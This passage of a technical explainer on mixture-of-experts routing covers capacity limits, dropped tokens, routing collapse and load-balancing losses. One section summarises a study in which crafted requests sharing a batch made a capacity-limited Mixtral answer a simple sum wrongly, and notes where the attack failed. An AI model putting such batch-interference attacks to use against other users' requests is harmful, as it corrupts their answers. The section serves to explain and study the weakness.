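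Smaller starting weights also made training more stable. The usual method draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(s/n), where n is the number of inputs and s is 1. Fedus and colleagues reduced s to 0.1, which makes the weights about a third as large. After 3,500 steps, the average quality over three runs was −2.72 instead of −3.60, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.68 to 0.01. Even with these measures, Switch-XXL was sometimes unstable. Many later models, including Mellum2, add a router z-loss, which penalises large logits.

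Fine-tuning raised a different problem, because a model with billions of extra parameters can easily memorise a small set of examples. Fedus and colleagues responded by randomly switching off 40% of the units inside the experts, but only 10% elsewhere. This raised the average score on GLUE, an easier benchmark related to SuperGLUE, from 84.7 to 85.2 and left the SuperGLUE score at 73.0. Switching off 30% everywhere lowered the SuperGLUE score to 70.7.

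### Rerouting and exploration

In the worked example with a factor of 1.25, 50 tokens have no slot while 306 slots are empty. Fedus and colleagues tried sending tokens without a slot to their second-choice experts, repeating the step until almost every token had a place. They called this method No-Token-Left-Behind and found no benefit from it. They suspected that once the network has learned to associate certain tokens with certain experts, sending a token elsewhere can do harm. If so, a second-choice expert may be no better than the residual path.

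"Switch Transformers" also tested adding randomness so that the router would sometimes try lower-ranked experts, as noisy top-k gating does. Choosing the expert at random, with the softmax scores as probabilities, worsened quality from −1.471 without exploration to −1.570. Randomly switching off parts of the router's input gave −1.480. Jitter, which multiplies the input by random factors close to 1, gave −1.468. The Switch models used jitter, although it improved on no exploration by only 0.003.

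### When other requests change the output

A capacity limit makes the model's output for one text depend on other, unrelated texts. Companies that run language models usually process many users' requests in one batch, and all the tokens in the batch share each expert's limited slots. If one request fills an expert, that expert cannot process a token from a later request, so the token leaves the layer with a different vector than it would have otherwise. The model may then give a different answer to the same request.

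Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could exploit this. They added a tight limit to Mixtral, which normally has none, and found inputs that made the model get a simple sum wrong when processed in the same batch. Putting the sum first in the batch protected it in their test, but this is not a complete defence when each token uses two experts. The usual procedure assigns every token's first choice before any token's second, so the first choices of later requests can still take slots that an earlier request needs for its second choices.

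The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not a practical attack. Hayes and colleagues controlled everything else in the batch and the batch's order. The correct answer started with a probability of only 26%, against about 20% for the wrong one, so a small disturbance could reverse their ranking. The attack failed when they shuffled the batch, when they raised the limit to twice the mean load, and when they tried it on unmodified Mixtral.

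### Computing without a limit

Gale and colleagues removed the limit by changing how a GPU runs the experts. A layer's expert computation can be arranged as one large matrix, with one block per expert along the diagonal and nothing elsewhere. Standard software requires all the blocks to be the same size. MegaBlocks builds each block from tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, so an expert that receives more tokens gets a taller block, and the GPU computes only the tiles in these blocks. No token has to be dropped, and each expert's token count needs padding only to the next multiple of 128.

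With the loads in the worked example, this padding would still be large, since 1,024 tokens would take up 1,536 rows. But padding never adds more than 127 rows per expert, so if every load were a hundred times larger, it would make up less than 1% of the total. Gale and colleagues expected thousands of tokens per expert, and their routines ran on average at 98.6% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard ones.

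They also measured how dropping tokens affects the loss, using models with 64 experts per layer and top-1 routing, trained on 10 billion tokens. With a capacity factor of 1, the experts lowered the loss by 0.15 compared with a dense model. Without dropping, the experts lowered it by 0.26, so the limit removed about 40% of the benefit. Avoiding drops by raising the capacity factor would have more than doubled the arithmetic in the routed layers. Gale and colleagues cite earlier models that needed factors as high as 11, because the busiest expert received 11 times the mean load.

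The Switch results suggest that a limit does much less harm, since lowering the factor from 2.0 to 1.0 reduced quality by only 0.007. Mellum2's developers likewise found no meaningful difference between factors of 1.0 and 1.5 in short runs. The harm most likely varies because the models dropped different shares of their tokens. A limit has little effect if the router already spreads tokens evenly, but it can reduce quality substantially if the router does not.

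MegaBlocks reached a given loss 1.38 to 4.35 times as fast as Tutel, a Microsoft library, when Tutel used padding to avoid dropping tokens. This comparison favors MegaBlocks, because padding used so much memory that Tutel had to use much smaller microbatches. When Tutel dropped tokens and used the best capacity factor for each model, MegaBlocks was 1.18 to 1.38 times as fast.

Removing the limit does not balance the load, so the device with the busiest experts still takes the longest. Early in training, when routing was most uneven, Mellum2's steps took about 15% longer without a limit than with a capacity factor of 1.5. The gap narrowed as the router learned to spread the tokens more evenly.

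It also does not make a token's output completely independent of the batch. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and standard GPU routines may choose the order according to the size of the batch. In a routed model, such a difference could change which of two experts with nearly equal scores receives the token. DeepSeek-AI wrote routines for DeepSeek-V4 that keep the order fixed, so a token's output is identical to the last bit wherever it is in the batch.

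### From one large expert to many small ones

Later designers kept the large number of experts but made each one smaller and used several per token. In Switch-C, an expert's inner layer, between its two matrix multiplications, has 6,144 units for token vectors of 2,080 numbers, about three times the vector's width. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes experts with inner layers of 2,048 units for vectors of 7,168 numbers, less than a third of the vector's width.

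| Model | Year | Routed experts per layer | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | 2021 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Mixtral | 2024 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 384 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 |

Splitting experts into smaller ones gives the router more combinations for the same amount of arithmetic. A layer that uses two of eight experts has 28 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four, the layer uses eight of 32 small experts and has about 10.5 million possible sets. Li traces this approach to DeepSeekMoE, which also introduced shared experts that process every token. These can hold knowledge that all tokens need, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Shared experts are optional, and Alibaba's Qwen3 uses 128 small experts per layer but no shared ones.

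The Kimi Team tested the value of a larger pool of experts by keeping eight active per token and varying the total. More experts consistently lowered the loss, but with diminishing returns. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 48 times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times less computation than a model with a ratio of 8, and 1.15 times less than one with a ratio of 32. The team chose 48 as a compromise, since larger pools also make the system more complex to run.

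Using eight experts brings back the network traffic that top-1 routing avoided. During DeepSeek-V3's training, communication between machines would have taken about as long as computation. Its developers therefore limited each token to four machines and ran communication and computation at the same time, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-AI removed the four-machine limit for DeepSeek-V4, which processes the experts in small groups and sends tokens to the next group while the current one computes.

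### Dropped tokens in current models

DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use, because its load stays balanced enough without a limit on each expert. DeepSeek-V4 keeps V3's settings unless DeepSeek-AI mentions a change, which suggests that it doesn't drop tokens either. Mellum2 also has no limit, and Li describes dropless computation as part of the most common design of 2026. Some research models still use top-1 routing, but those in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* use it without a limit.

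Limits have returned in some fine-tuning, where the text often comes from a single field and goes mostly to a few experts. Li, Meng and colleagues (*CIPHER-MoE*, 2026) found that 10% of the experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, took more than 88% of the load on such text. When they tried to fine-tune DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a limit, the run ran out of memory before completing one step.

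This method caps each expert's load and keeps the tokens whose vectors are closest in direction to the expert's row of the router matrix, rather than those that come first in the batch. A token dropped by one expert still goes to its other experts and to any shared ones, so it loses much less than a dropped token in the Switch Transformer.

Li and colleagues tested this on three large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5, with training text from three fields. Dropping the excess assignments made training 1.13 to 1.94 times as fast as having no limit, and scores were higher in six of the nine comparisons. They also tried rerouting the excess to other suitable experts with free slots, and concluded that this worked less well than dropping. But dropping scored higher in only five of the nine cases, and rerouting in the other four. Rerouting was slower than dropping in all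 nine, so finding another expert for the excess tokens brought no reliable benefit, as in the Switch experiments.

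## How routing collapses onto a few experts

Capacity limits and rerouting deal with overload after the router has caused it. The overload usually grows during training because the experts that process the most tokens improve fastest and then attract even more tokens. Without correction, this feedback can lead to routing collapse.

### The feedback loop

If a layer has eight experts and sends each token to one of them, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives a mean load of 128 tokens per expert. The experts all start with random weights, so none is good at the task yet.

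1. The router's starting weights are random too, so some experts score slightly higher than others. Suppose expert 1 receives 160 tokens and expert 8 receives 90.
2. Expert 1 learns from 160 examples and expert 8 from only 90, so expert 1 improves faster.
3. Expert 1's output now lowers the loss more, so g · E₁(x) becomes more negative.
4. Expert 1's row of W moves further towards the vectors of the tokens it processed, and its logit also rises for other tokens with partly similar vectors.
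5. In the next batch, some tokens that used to go to other experts go to expert 1, and the cycle repeats with a larger gap.

Expert 8 might have become just as good with the same training, but the router cannot learn this from tokens that expert 8 never processed.

The second step depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, measured this step in small language models trained with AdamW, a common optimiser. Experts that received more tokens tended to have larger weight changes, but the correlation was fairly weak (0.38).

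The same loop also produces useful specialisation. If one expert improves on code and another on poetry, each expert's row of W moves towards its own kind of token, and the load can stay even. The loop leads to collapse when a row moves towards features that nearly all tokens share, because that expert's logit then rises for almost every token.

### Early observations

Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, observed the problem in small image and speech models. The experts that did best on the first few examples overpowered the rest. To prevent this, the researchers capped how far any expert's total gate weight could exceed the average, then removed the cap for the last part of training. Their layers ran every expert on every input and weighted the outputs, so the feedback loop can start without top-k selection.

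Shazeer and colleagues saw the same thing in their much larger layers and measured its effects. They trained a language model that sent each word to four of 256 experts, with no balancing term. The busiest expert received 17.8 times the mean load, a MaxVio of 16.8. Since the average expert processed 1.6% of the words, the busiest one processed about 28%. The router's weights started at zero, and random noise initially spread the words evenly, so the imbalance must have developed during training.

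Without a balancing term, the model reached a perplexity of 39.8, while five versions with one reached 35.6 or 35.7. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so the imbalance raised perplexity about as much as removing 224 of the 256 experts. The standard deviation of the experts' loads was 3.0 times the mean. A standard conversion for N experts, N / (1 + 3.0²), gives the equivalent of about 25 equally used experts, which is close to the 32 in the balanced model.

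This was a partial collapse. If the same four experts had processed every word, the busiest would have had 64 times the mean load.

### A tipping point with two experts

The loop does not always run away, because other parts of training pull the router back. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, asks when the feedback wins. The model has two experts, each with a single score rᵢ that applies to all tokens. The router picks expert i with probability

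pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / (exp(r₁/T) + exp(r₂/T))

where a higher temperature T makes the choice more even. After each choice, both scores change:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + η (a · 1[i was picked] − γ rᵢ + bᵢ)

The number a is the reward for the expert the router picked, and γ pulls every score back towards zero. The term bᵢ is a constant outside push, which may arise, for example, because the data suit one expert better, and η is a small step size.

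When the steps are small, the randomness averages out. The difference between the scores, y = r₁ − r₂, then follows

dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γ y + h

where h = b₁ − b₂, and tanh(y/2T) is the difference between the two experts' shares of the tokens.

Suppose there is no outside push, so h = 0. Equal load, y = 0, is then always a possible resting state, but it may be an unstable one. For small y, tanh(y/2T) is close to y/2T, which gives

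dy/dt ≈ (a/2T − γ) y

A small imbalance dies out if a is below 2γT and grows if a is above it. With γ = T = 1, the threshold is 2. At a = 1.9, the load returns to an even split. At a = 3, one expert ends up with 93% of the tokens, and at a = 4 with 98%. Tiny early differences decide which expert gets most of the tokens.

Above the threshold, the model also shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as on the current settings. With a = 4 and a slight push towards expert 1 (h = 0.1), expert 1 starts with an equal load but soon takes about 98% of the tokens. If the push then disappears, expert 1 keeps its 98%, because the reward for being picked is enough to maintain the lead. Expert 1 loses its lead only if the push goes past −1.07, which is in the opposite direction and more than ten times as strong as the original. Removing the cause of a collapse therefore may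 not undo it. Kiselev found the same pattern when simulating batches of tokens at a = 4 while slowly raising and lowering the push.

For N experts, equal load becomes unstable when a exceeds NγT. This threshold determines only when a small imbalance starts to grow, so layers with many experts are not necessarily safer. With eight experts, γ = T = 1 and a = 6, equal load is stable because a is below 8. But the same equations have a second stable state in which one expert has 98% of the tokens, and a large enough disturbance could move the layer into it.

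Kiselev also trained very small networks that had two experts and sent each input to only one. In one network, each expert could fit only a straight line, and the target consisted of two different curves, so the task needed both experts. With an outside push and no balancing penalty, almost all inputs went to one expert and the error rose. A weak penalty barely changed this, while a stronger one evened out the load and lowered the error. Handwritten digit recognition gave a similar result, but only because Kiselev kept the experts very narrow. When one expert is wide enough to solve the whole task, collapse hardly affects accuracy, much as in the 1991 vowel experiment.

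With hard top-1 selection, an expert in these networks could also stop receiving inputs altogether, and Kiselev describes some of these states as practically irreversible. The equations do not cover this behavior because they always give both experts some chance of being picked.

In this model, feedback through a softmax is enough to produce a sudden and lasting collapse. We don't know how close a real language model is to the threshold, because nobody has measured a and γ in one. The model also assumes the feedback instead of deriving it from training, so the router rewards an expert for being picked whether or not the expert did well. The experts cannot specialise either, because their scores do not depend on the token.

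### Why an abandoned expert is slow to return

Suppose an expert has almost dropped out of use, and then becomes the better choice, perhaps because the training text changes. Gradient descent should now raise its probability. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show why this can take very long. For a softmax router whose experts stay fixed, the probabilities p follow

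dp/dt = −J(p)² g, with J(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ

Here g has one entry per expert, gᵢ, which is the dot product g · Eᵢ(x) from the earlier formulas (negative when more of that expert's output would help). Multiplying a list of numbers v by J(p) turns entry i into

pᵢ (vᵢ − the average of v weighted by p)

so the result for a rarely used expert is close to zero.

This multiplication happens twice, first in the gradient on the logits and again when the change in the logits becomes a change in the probabilities. An expert with a probability of 0.001 contributes almost nothing to the output, so the gradient on its logit is about a thousandth of what it could be. Even a substantial rise in that logit would then add little to the probability. Together, the two multiplications slow the rise in the expert's probability by a factor of about a million.

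With two experts, the equation becomes

dp/dt = 2p² (1 − p)² Δ

where p is the probability of the better expert and Δ is its advantage, the other expert's entry in g minus its own. At p = 0.5 the speed is 0.125Δ, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.0002Δ, about 640 times slower. If the advantage stays constant, the time needed to recover from a small starting probability ε is roughly 1/(2εΔ). A start that is ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as long.

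The table gives the time the better expert takes to reach a probability of 0.5 when Δ = 1. The last two columns are for comparison. In one, only one factor of J slows the expert down, and in the other, training adjusts the probabilities directly, without a softmax.

| Starting probability | Softmax with gradient descent | One factor of J | No softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
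| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

With three or more experts, recovery can be much faster. If the router relies most on the expert that is now doing worst, that expert's logit drops quickly. Because softmax probabilities add up to one, this frees probability for the others, including the abandoned one. If the effect stays strong, the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The abandoned expert then recovers mainly because the leading expert performs badly, rather than because of its own quality.

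Xu and colleagues also analyse experts that keep learning. Each expert's output changes at a rate proportional to its probability, which formalises the second step of the feedback loop. In this version, no expert's probability ever falls to zero, because the error disappears as the experts learn to fit the target, and the router then stops changing. But the guaranteed minimum probability shrinks exponentially as the experts learn more slowly relative to the router. An expert can therefore end with a tiny share, and once the error is gone, nothing increases it.

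For simplicity, the theory assumes a squared error, plain gradient descent in continuous time, and an output to which every expert contributes. The result on learning experts also assumes a single target that all of them can move towards freely. The 1/ε rule holds only if the advantage stays positive and fairly constant until the expert has recovered.

Recovery could be harder in a real top-k layer. When an expert is outside the top k for a token, the router gets no evidence of that expert's advantage. The expert also doesn't train on those tokens, so its advantage may disappear as the other experts improve. AdamW may make recovery easier, because it enlarges gradients that are consistently small. This could cancel one of the two factors of J and bring recovery closer to the middle column of the table. Both points are inferences from how the methods work, and the theory does not test them.

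Xu and colleagues solved the equations numerically and got the predicted times, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that it describes language models. They therefore also trained a small transformer on news text, with six layers, eight experts per layer, two experts per token, and no balancing loss. In each of the middle layers, they picked an expert and lowered its average probability to between 0.005 and 0.04. They then trained for 1,024 steps and recorded when the average climbed back to 0.05 and stayed there for two measurements in a row.

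Each run had a twin with the same starting weights and batches, but without one part of the router's gradient. For the class of news that had most favoured the suppressed expert, that expert's row of W and a rival's row both received the average of their two gradients, so this class no longer pushed the rows apart.

| Setting | Pairs of runs | Average steps to recover, normal training | Added delay in the twin (95% interval) |
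|---|---|---|---|
| No dropped tokens | 16 | 796 | 44 (31 to 58) |
| Capacity factor 1.25 | 8 | 811 | 59 (40 to 81) |

In the averages, an expert that never recovered counts as taking all 1,024 steps. The share of experts that recovered within those steps also fell by 8.6 percentage points in both settings.

The delay was consistent but small, about 6 to 7%. It shows that a difference in gradient between kinds of text helps a suppressed expert recover, though most of the recovery happened without it. Xu and colleagues did not compare the twin with a control missing an equally large but unrelated part of the gradient, so part of the delay may come from a weaker signal. The experiment also does not test the 1/ε rule, because it does not compare recovery times with predictions from measured advantages.

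A router can also get stuck because its logits become too large. *Why Routers Freeze* (Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara) analyses networks with a fixed number of experts as their layers become infinitely wide. With the standard scaling of starting weights and learning rates, the router's logits after a single step of feature learning grow without limit as width increases. The softmax or sigmoid then saturates and the router's gradient vanishes. The effect would be less extreme in real networks, which have finite width, but it suggests that a very wide model's routes could freeze before its experts have learned much. The paper also derives a different scaling that restores stability.

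### Imbalance before training begins

The feedback loop needs an initial difference between experts, and a network can start with a large one. A random router spreads tokens evenly only if their vectors point in different directions. Write each token's vector as x = μ + ξ, where μ is the average of all the vectors and ξ is what distinguishes this one. The logits are then

W x = W μ + W ξ

The first term is the same for every token. If μ is long compared with the typical ξ, the experts that score highest on W μ receive nearly all the tokens.

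Suppose a random router has two experts, the token vectors have equal length, and the differences ξ point in random directions. Suppose also that W μ favours expert 1 by one standard deviation, a typical amount. If the average cosine similarity between tokens (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.07, expert 1 gets 61% of the tokens. At a similarity of 0.4 it gets 79%, and at 0.9 it gets 99.9%.

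Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (ICML 2026 workshop) that this geometry determines how even the load is at the start of training. In deep transformers, token vectors tend to become more alike from layer to layer, and as they do, routing concentrates on fewer experts. Multiplying what each block adds by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, is a known way to stabilise deep networks, and they argue that it also makes the starting load more even.

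Tokens with similar vectors are still routed similarly after training. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compared pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five trained models. Tokens with similar vectors always had similar logits, because the router only multiplies each vector by a matrix, and a small difference between vectors stays small unless the matrix greatly amplifies it. Tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar logits too.

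Routing can recover from a poor start if training balances the load across experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports how many experts were starved, meaning they received less than 5% of their fair share, in four large models. With a balancing mechanism running, the number fell to nearly zero early in training and stayed there.

### Muon and the first expert layer

The optimiser affects how alike the token vectors become. Many recent open models use Muon instead of AdamW for most of their weight matrices. AdamW rescales each entry of an update separately, whereas Muon adjusts the whole update matrix so that it is roughly equally strong in every direction in which it acts.

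Hernanz expected Muon to make balancing easier because it would change an expert's weights by about the same amount however many tokens the expert received. This would weaken the second step of the feedback loop. The prediction about update size was right, as the correlation between an expert's load and the size of its update fell from 0.38 to 0.02.

But Muon made the first expert layer harder to balance. The models used four of 32 experts per token and added a bias to each expert's score to keep the load even. Hernanz measured the gap between the largest and smallest bias in a layer, which shows how strong a preference the biases have to cancel. Muon raised this gap from 0.084 to 0.194 on average in the first expert layer, but by only about 0.02 in the other six. The first-layer increase appeared in all three original pairs of runs and in nine later ones.

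The cause lay mostly outside the router. When Hernanz trained the rest of the network with Muon, the gap was large whichever optimiser trained the router. Under Muon, the vectors reaching the first router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.07 under AdamW. The component these vectors shared gave every token the same preference for certain experts. The biases move only a little at each step, so they took hundreds of steps to offset this preference. During that time, the busiest expert had about four times the mean load.

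To test this explanation, Hernanz subtracted the batch's average vector from the first router's input, which removes the shared preference W μ. Over the first 3,000 steps, the busiest expert's load fell to between 1.11 and 1.16 times the mean, about the same as under AdamW, and the loss barely changed. This is strong evidence that the shared part of the vectors caused the early overload.

A shared direction does not always lead to a large overload. At half the learning rate, the vectors stayed just as similar, but the busiest expert had only 1.7 times the mean load, and the model reached a slightly lower loss. The rows of W differed less along the shared direction, so the tokens' common part did not favour any expert very strongly. High similarity was not necessary either. When Hernanz used Muon only for the routed experts, the bias gap was even larger, at 0.41, with a similarity of just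 0.15. The reason is still unknown.

These results seem to contradict the workshop paper by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who found that Muon preserves balance better than AdamW. Hernanz compared the two optimizers directly by training models without the balancing bias. The table gives the effective number of experts in use, which would be 32 if all received equal loads.

| Effective experts in use, without the bias | AdamW | Muon |
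|---|---|---|
| Average over all expert layers | 11.0 | 17.2 |
| First expert layer | 9.6 | 6.5 |

The two findings are compatible because Muon made the load more even on average but less even in the first expert layer. There was a hint of this in the earlier experiments. By Hernanz's account, when Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick trained a 500-million-parameter model without balancing, Muon kept the load more even over the first 1,000 steps, except in the first layer when they left out the 1/√L scaling. In that case, the two optimisers did about equally badly.

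The proposed mechanisms are also compatible. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick credit the benefit to the even updates that Muon makes to the router and the experts. Using Muon for the router did help in Hernanz's models. When the rest of the network used Muon, switching only the router to AdamW raised the busiest expert's early load from 4.1 to 6.6 times the mean. About half the size of AdamW's router updates lay along the shared direction, compared with a sixth for Muon, so AdamW shifted all tokens' preferences together much more. Muon's updates to the router therefore reduce imbalance, but Muon also makes the router's inputs more alike in the first expert layer, where this second effect was stronger.

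Hernanz's models are very small, with 55 and 108 million parameters active per token, and were trained on at most three billion tokens. In the larger model, the imbalance was worse and lasted longer, and the busiest expert still had more than twice the mean load at the end of training. Hernanz also cites a separate comparison at 60 billion parameters, with one run per optimiser. Early in training, the load in the first expert layer was again far less even under Muon.

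AdamW does not always avoid the problem at scale. According to Hernanz's review of model reports, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW and two balancing methods, but the busiest expert in the first expert layer still received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times its fair share after 12 trillion tokens. Collapse can also begin late. In a trial run for Poolside's Laguna M.1 model, it started after about 450 billion tokens and spread through the first three expert layers until training failed.

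## Load-balancing losses

One way to prevent routing collapse is to add a load-balancing loss to the training objective, so that gradient descent also moves the router towards using the experts evenly. An expert's load is a count of tokens, which provides no gradient, so these losses use a smooth quantity that tends to rise and fall with the load.

### Importance and load

Shazeer and colleagues used two losses. They defined an expert's importance as the sum of its gate weights over a batch, and penalised uneven importance:

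importance loss = w · CV(importance)²

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the experts' values divided by their mean, so it is zero when all the values are equal. The constant w sets the penalty's strength. Gate weights change smoothly with the logits, so gradient descent can reduce this loss directly.

Equal importance doesn't guarantee equal load. If one expert processes 100 tokens with a gate weight of 0.8 and another processes 400 tokens with a gate weight of 0.2, both have an importance of 80, but the second does four times as much work. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a load loss, based on the chance that noisy top-k gating selects an expert for a token:

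P(x, i) = Φ((zᵢ − cutoff) / σᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the expert's logit without noise, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its noise, and the cutoff is the kth-highest noisy logit among the other experts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert whose logit is one standard deviation below the cutoff has a 16% chance of being selected. Summing these probabilities over the batch gives a smooth estimate of the expert's load, and the load loss is w · CV² of these estimates across experts.

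The table shows the results for the 256-expert language model that had partly collapsed without any balancing.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

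Either loss alone prevented the collapse, and changing their weights a hundredfold barely affected perplexity. The load loss mainly helped the hardware, by lowering the load on the busiest expert.

### One loss from two averages

GShard and the Switch Transformer replaced the two losses with a single, simpler one:

loss = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, and fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i. Pᵢ is expert i's average softmax score over all tokens in the batch, including those sent to other experts. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) gives the GShard version in the same form. Under even routing, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/N, so the sum of fᵢPᵢ is 1/N and the loss equals α for any number of experts.

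Since fᵢ is a count, only Pᵢ carries a gradient, and fᵢ acts as a fixed weight within each training step, as *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains. For a token with softmax scores p, in a batch of T tokens, the gradient on the logit of expert j is

∂loss/∂zⱼ = (αN/T) pⱼ (fⱼ − Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ)

The sum on the right is the average load share of the experts, weighted by this token's scores. If expert j's load share is above that average, the gradient is positive and gradient descent lowers the expert's logit, and if it is below, the logit rises.

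Suppose there are two experts, 80% of tokens go to expert 1, and one token has scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average load is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Leaving out the constant αN/T, the gradient is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.56) = +0.144 for expert 1 and 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.56) = −0.144 for expert 2. Gradient descent therefore slightly lowers the token's score for expert 1 and raises its score for expert 2. Tokens whose score for expert 1 was only narrowly higher switch to expert 2.

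This gradient has the same form as the one from the language-modelling loss, but with the load fⱼ in place of g · Eⱼ(x), the term for the expert's effect on that loss. It therefore does not depend on how well an expert suits the token. It also reaches every expert on every token, whether or not the expert ran, so it can directly raise an abandoned expert's score pⱼ. The effect is weak when pⱼ is low, so the balancing loss should be better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

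A product of these two averages does not obviously even out the load, and Su Jianlin remarks in one of the posts in *English (unofficial) translations of posts at kexue.fm* that researchers usually cite the formula without proof. Su's explanation, which a later post in *MoE Tour* also uses, starts from the squared imbalance ½ Σ (fᵢ − 1/N)². This has no usable gradient, so Su substitutes the gradient of Pᵢ for that of fᵢ (a straight-through estimator), which gives Σ (fᵢ − 1/N) ∇Pᵢ. The 1/N part disappears because the Pᵢ add up to one, which leaves Σ fᵢ ∇Pᵢ, the gradient of the product loss without its constants. The loss therefore reduces imbalance to the extent that an expert's load follows its average score.

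### Why the value of the loss is a poor gauge

Load and average score can differ widely. Suppose there are two experts and every token has scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Top-1 routing sends every token to expert 1, so the load f is (1, 0), while the average score P is (0.51, 0.49). The loss divided by α is 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, barely above its value of 1 for even routing, although expert 2 receives no tokens.

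The value can also fall below 1. Suppose 60% of the tokens have scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and the other 40% have scores of 0 and 1. Then

f = (0.6, 0.4)

P = (0.6 × 0.51, 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 1) = (0.306, 0.694)

loss / α = 2 × (0.6 × 0.306 + 0.4 × 0.694) = 0.92

Fedus and colleagues wrote that a uniform distribution minimizes the loss, and *MoETTA* (2025) presents a proof that the loss cannot fall below 1 with top-1 routing. The example contradicts both claims. The proof relies on a token's highest score being at least 1/N, so each expert's average score over the tokens it receives is also at least 1/N. But Pᵢ is the expert's average over all tokens, including those sent to other experts, and this can be much lower.

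When every Pᵢ equals 1/N, the loss has the same value for any loads, but its gradient can still push the router towards balance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) concludes from the constant value that the loss stops pushing towards balance, which is not true in general. For example, when all tokens have scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the loss is only 2% above its value for even routing, but the gradient on expert 1's logit, without its constant, is 0.51 × (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.25, almost the largest possible with two experts.

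The formula is therefore useful for producing a gradient but not for measuring balance. A better way to monitor balance during training is to count the tokens each expert receives, using a metric such as MaxVio, which is 1.0 in the first example and 0.2 in the second.

### Choosing the strength

The coefficient α weights the balancing gradient against the language-modelling gradient. Su explains in *MoE World Tour* that too large a value interferes with the main loss, while too small a value leaves the load uneven. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the training loss. Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by instead adjusting a bias for each expert, which adds no gradient.

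Values of α are hard to transfer between models, partly because definitions of the loss differ. When each token goes to k experts, some formulas divide the counts by k so that the fᵢ add up to one. In others the fᵢ add up to k, so the same α has k times the effect.

### Which tokens to balance

The loss also depends on which tokens f and P are averaged over. Large models train on a global batch of hundreds of sequences, split into microbatches of a few sequences each. Many frameworks compute f and P within each microbatch and average the resulting losses. This requires an even load within every microbatch, which is much stricter than an even load across the global batch.

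Suppose one microbatch contains only code and another only poetry, and the router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the poetry to expert 2, with scores close to 1. Over both microbatches together, f and P are each (0.5, 0.5), and the loss divided by α is 1. Within each microbatch, one expert receives every token, so this value is about 2. Computing the loss per microbatch therefore penalises the specialisation that experts are supposed to develop.

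Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, measured the effect. They computed f over the tokens of many devices, which requires the devices to exchange only N counts per layer. For a fixed f, the loss is linear in P, so each device can combine the shared f with its own P, and the average over devices is exactly the loss for all their tokens together.

When there are too few devices to hold the global batch at once, training processes it in several rounds before updating the weights. In this case, Qiu and colleagues keep a running total of the counts in a buffer and reset it after each update.

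The table compares narrow and wide balancing. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Total and active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 49.0 | 21.3 | 7.347 |
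| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 49.8 | 25.4 | 7.198 |
| 15 and 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.778 |
| 15 and 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.603 |
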